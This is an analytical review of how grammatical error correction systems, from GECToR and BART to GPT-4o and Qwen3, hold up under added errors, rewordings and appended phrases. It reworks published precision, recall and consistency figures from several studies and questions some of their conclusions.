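### Seven systems with added errors

Tang and colleagues tested four sequence-to-sequence systems and three versions of GECToR, an edit-tagging system. One of the four, LM-Critic, is a Transformer trained without human corrections. The table gives results on CoNLL-2014 before any retraining. The attacked scores are averages over four attacks, and the last column comes from a separate test with one added error per sentence.

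| System | F0.5, original text | F0.5, attacked text | Points lost | Added errors restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 61.8 | 34.9 | 26.9 | 32.6% |
| BERT-fuse | 62.6 | 34.1 | 28.5 | 33.6% |
| BART | 62.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 38.2% |
| LM-Critic | 55.5 | 34.5 | 21.0 | 34.5% |
| GECToR (BERT) | 63.0 | 37.4 | 25.6 | 33.4% |
| GECToR (RoBERTa) | 62.9 | 39.0 | 23.9 | 36.9% |
| GECToR (XLNet) | 65.3 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 35.5% |

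BERT-fuse lost the most and LM-Critic the least, but LM-Critic's score under attack is probably too high. Its F0.5 was 32.7 with synonyms and 32.6 with learner-like errors, and its precision and recall were nearly the same in both tests. Every other system scored at least ten points lower with synonyms than with learner-like errors, so somebody may have entered similar results twice. If LM-Critic also scored ten points lower with synonyms, its average would be about 32, the lowest of the seven.

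All three versions of GECToR scored higher under attack than any sequence-to-sequence system. With learner-like errors, the XLNet version scored 42.7 and BART 36.8. This lead almost disappeared with back-translation, the one attack that doesn't target a system's weak spots, where all seven systems scored between 34.9 and 36.9. The other attacks find weak spots differently in the two kinds of system, so part of the lead may mean only that they are worse at finding GECToR's.

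Neither design had clearly better recovery rates. With one added error, the sequence-to-sequence systems restored 34.7% on average and the edit-tagging systems 35.3%. With two or three errors, the edit-tagging systems were again ahead by about half a point. The best and worst rates both came from sequence-to-sequence systems, BART and the Transformer respectively. BART's lead over the XLNet version was about 35 sentences out of 1,300, which could be chance. Tang and colleagues write that the sequence-to-sequence systems did "obviously better" than the edit-tagging ones, which these figures don't support. The claim may refer to the retrained systems, where the sequence-to-sequence average was 1.3 points higher, but even that lead is small.

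### An early test of GPT-3.5

Tang and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3.5. With examples in the prompt, its F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 fell from 34.8 to 30.6 when learner-like errors were added to the text. The Transformer lost six times as much (25.1 points) under the same kind of attack but still scored higher, at 36.7.

Most of the difference between GPT-3.5's loss and the Transformer's could come from their starting scores, so GPT-3.5's smaller loss doesn't show that it handled the errors better. Its precision was only 32.1 before the attack, so it had less precision to lose. If an attack added 50 false positives for every 100 reference edits and changed nothing else, the Transformer's F0.5 would fall by about 22 points, from 61.8 to 39.6, while GPT-3.5's would fall by about seven, from 34.8 to 27.5.

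### Consistency and the number of edits

In 2023, *RobustGEC* compared five systems, including SynGEC, LLaMA and ChatGPT, on harmless rewordings. SynGEC is a version of BART that also receives information about sentence structure from a parser. LLaMA is an open language model, and the version tested had seven billion parameters and extra training on corrections. For ChatGPT, the researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo, which they accessed in April 2023 and gave only an instruction.

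| System | Edits per 100 reference edits | CRS | CRS predicted from edits | Recall, original text | Recall, worst variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 64 | 46.8 | – | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| BART | 69 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 31.4 |
| SynGEC | 69 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 38.8 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA | 73 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 29.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 134 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 49.5 | 40.5 |

*RobustGEC* suggests that GECToR was the most consistent because of its architecture, which has only an encoder and chooses each label separately. In a sequence-to-sequence system, a change in the context can affect both the encoder and the decoder, and each word the decoder writes can influence the next. GECToR's earlier corrections can still affect later ones, because it corrects its own output in several passes.

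A simpler explanation is that some systems make more edits. CRS requires all the corrections in a case to stay the same, so a system that makes more edits has more chances to fail. If each edit is equally likely to survive all the rewordings, a system that makes twice as many edits as GECToR would have a CRS of 0.468², or about 22%. The fourth column applies this rule to each system's actual number of edits, calculated from its published precision and recall. The predictions for BART, SynGEC and gpt-3.5-turbo are within a point of their actual scores, without any reference to architecture. Only LLaMA was clearly less consistent than predicted.

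The rule is rough, since it predicts a CRS of about 57 for the version of GECToR with a stronger bias towards its "keep" label, which scored 51.3. Results for the separate test sets are mixed. On CoNLL-2014, GECToR made more edits than BART (70 per 100 reference edits, against 63) and was still more consistent, as the architectural explanation would predict. On TEM-8, GECToR made fewer edits than BART (68 against 78), but its lead in CRS was smaller than the rule predicts. Any benefit from the architecture therefore seems to be small. BART and GECToR are fairly comparable, since they had the same training data and similar sizes (406 million and 354 million parameters).

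Adding a parser didn't make BART more consistent. *RobustGEC* suggests that changes in the context may disturb the parser too.

A system's low consistency doesn't necessarily help someone who wants to hide errors from it. gpt-3.5-turbo corrected 40.5% of the errors on its worst variants, more than the 39.1% that GECToR corrected on its best. All five systems lost between 17% and 21% of their correct edits on their worst variants, and gpt-3.5-turbo lost 18%.

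### How free rewriting lowers consistency

A language model that rewrites freely can often correct an error in several good ways. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the small 2024 language model LLaMA3-8B changed "avoid a debate over if your loved one is sick" to "avoid debating whether your loved one is sick". When the researchers added the word "sad" earlier in the sentence, the model wrote "avoid debating if" instead. Both versions are acceptable, but CRS and P-CRS count the difference as a failure.

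Scores based on reference edits also penalise acceptable rewriting. Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, measured an F0.5 of 59.6 for GPT-4 on the BEA-2019 test set, well below the 70.4 to 75.9 they list for systems trained on corrections. They then showed three annotators a sample of GPT-4's corrections beside human ones. On average, the annotators preferred GPT-4's version 68% of the time, with individual figures ranging from 57% to 87%. GPT-4 also made unrequested changes. Although the prompt asked for conservative corrections, it translated "frigo" and "amianto" in one learner's sentence into "fridge" and "asbestos".

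Singh and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to errors in text, but their main evidence comes from comparing numerical representations of texts, not from corrections. They added up to five kinds of damage to a text, such as misspellings and deleted words, and compared the representations of the damaged and original versions. For BEA-2019 sentences, the similarity was 98% with one kind of damage and 91% with five. The representations came from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that doesn't write corrections. The results show that a text keeps much of its meaning when it contains errors. But a corrector also has to notice the errors, so a representation that hardly changes when errors appear is weak evidence of how well a model would correct them.

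### Newer language models

The best recent comparison is the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which includes GPT-4o (2024) and several sizes of Qwen3 (2025). The table shows results on TEM-8 text with both rewordings and added sentences.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | P-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46.9 | 64.8 | 49.6 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 69.6 |
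| GECToR | 39.5 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 67.6 |
| T5 | 23.2 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 16.2 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 56.8 |

The two strongest language models corrected nearly twice as many errors as GECToR, with higher precision. They also beat it on the altered BEA-2019 and CoNLL-2014 texts. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher on TEM-8, with F0.5 rising from 24.1 at 4 billion parameters to 36.3 at 14 billion and 49.6 at 235 billion.

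The consistency results also differ from the 2023 results. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B had higher P-CRS scores than GECToR, although they made many more edits. One reason may be the prompt, which asked for the fewest possible edits and forbade paraphrasing. This result needs confirmation because the study's consistency figures probably contain copying errors.

These results don't show which system lost the most. GECToR's F0.5 on TEM-8 fell 17.3 points from 55.6 on the original text, but Wang and colleagues give no original scores for GPT-4o or Qwen3-235B. If GPT-4o had scored 66 on the original text, it would have lost as much as GECToR. The paper's appendix gives original scores for BEA-2019 and CoNLL-2014, but only for GECToR. Subtracting the scores on altered text from these would be misleading, because the original scores cover the standard test sets, while the scores on altered text cover only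 a selection of cases.

The prompt may also have put the language models at a disadvantage. It describes the input as exactly one sentence and asks for exactly one sentence back, but the altered TEM-8 inputs average almost five sentences. A model that followed this instruction would have to drop or merge sentences. Wang and colleagues don't mention adapting the prompt for longer texts.

As of December 2026, there seem to be no comparable published robustness tests of newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1-Pro. GPT-4o's results shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

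### Which test set is least consistent?

*RobustGEC* reports that systems were most consistent on TEM-8 and least consistent on BEA-2019. The second finding depends on the measure, as GECToR's results show:

| | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 | TEM-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 23.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| Average number of errors | 2.60 | 3.12 | 1.47 |
| Sentences with errors | 90% | 67% | almost 100% |
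| F0.5, original text | 40.3 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| CRS | 45.4 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| P-CRS | 87.6 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| Best-to-worst gap in F0.5 | 17.4 | 26.0 | 24.3 |

BEA-2019 had the lowest P-CRS and the widest gap for four of the five systems, but four of the five had their lowest CRS on CoNLL-2014. The two measures may differ because a third of the BEA-2019 sentences need no corrections, and a system can often leave such a sentence alone in every variant. Its failures would then be concentrated in the other two-thirds, which lowers P-CRS more than CRS.

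TEM-8 most likely did best because it has the fewest errors per sentence, so there are fewer corrections to keep the same. BART's CRS was 43.4 on CoNLL-2014 and 48.6 on TEM-8. If each of its edits were equally stable on both sets, the lower number of edits alone would have raised the score to more than 50. *RobustGEC* attributes the result to exam errors having definite corrections, but the number of errors could account for all of it. Sentence length can't explain the result, because TEM-8 has the longest sentences, and neither can a match with training data, because four of the systems trained on learners' writing, not exam errors.

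A system that scores higher on the original text has more points to lose, which affects the gap. GECToR's gap on BEA-2019 was the widest in points, but it was 46% of the original F0.5, compared with 55% on TEM-8. Relative to the original score, TEM-8 was the worst set for all four trained systems, although it was the best by P-CRS.

### Test sets under attack

The four-word phrase tested by Raina and colleagues raised Gramformer's zero-edit fraction by a far larger percentage on CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 than on FCE, but this may be because the fraction started lower on those two sets. A rise of 16 percentage points is a 40% increase from 0.40 but a 107% increase from 0.15. Low starting values are plausible for CoNLL-2014 because its sentences have more errors than those in FCE, and for BEA-2019 because Gramformer made about 126 edits per 100 reference edits on it, compared with 85 on FCE.

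GECToR's results support this explanation. A phrase made for GECToR raised its zero-edit fraction slightly more on FCE (11 points) than on BEA-2019 (9) or CoNLL-2014 (8). Familiarity with the texts is a less likely reason for Gramformer's results, because its further training included material from the sources of both FCE and BEA-2019, yet the relative effects on those two sets were very different.

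When attacks add errors, the test set that loses most depends on the attack. The Transformer tested by Tang and colleagues lost 44% of its F0.5 on both CoNLL-2014 and FCE, averaged over the four attacks. Learner-like errors lowered its score by 33 points on FCE and 25 on CoNLL-2014, but synonyms lowered it by 27 on FCE and 36 on CoNLL-2014. FCE has fewer reference edits per sentence, so each added error that survives should lower precision more. This fits the results for learner-like errors but not for synonyms. BEA-2019 can't be compared because its original and attacked scores appear to come from different texts.

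### Lost recall and lost precision

The appended phrase and the other changes damage corrections in different ways:

| Change | System and test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word phrase | Gramformer, FCE | 51.6 → 51.3 (−1%) | 43.7 → 30.7 (−30%) |
| Learner-like errors | Transformer, CoNLL-2014 | 68.9 → 36.5 (−47%) | 43.9 → 37.8 (−14%) |
| Sentences added | GECToR, TEM-8 | 62.4 → 38.4 (−38%) | 38.7 → 33.6 (−13%) |
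| Worst rewording | BART, all *RobustGEC* cases | 55.1 → 35.8 (−35%) | 37.9 → 31.4 (−17%) |

With the phrase, nearly all of the drop in F0.5 comes from recall. With learner-like errors, the loss of precision alone would have lowered the Transformer's F0.5 from 61.8 to 37.8, and the loss of recall alone only to 59.2. Much of that lost precision probably comes from added errors that the Transformer left uncorrected, whereas GECToR's loss came from unwanted edits it made.

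Precision drops on the worst rewordings partly because *RobustGEC* chose them by lowest F0.5. Choosing the variants with the lowest recall would reveal more missed errors.
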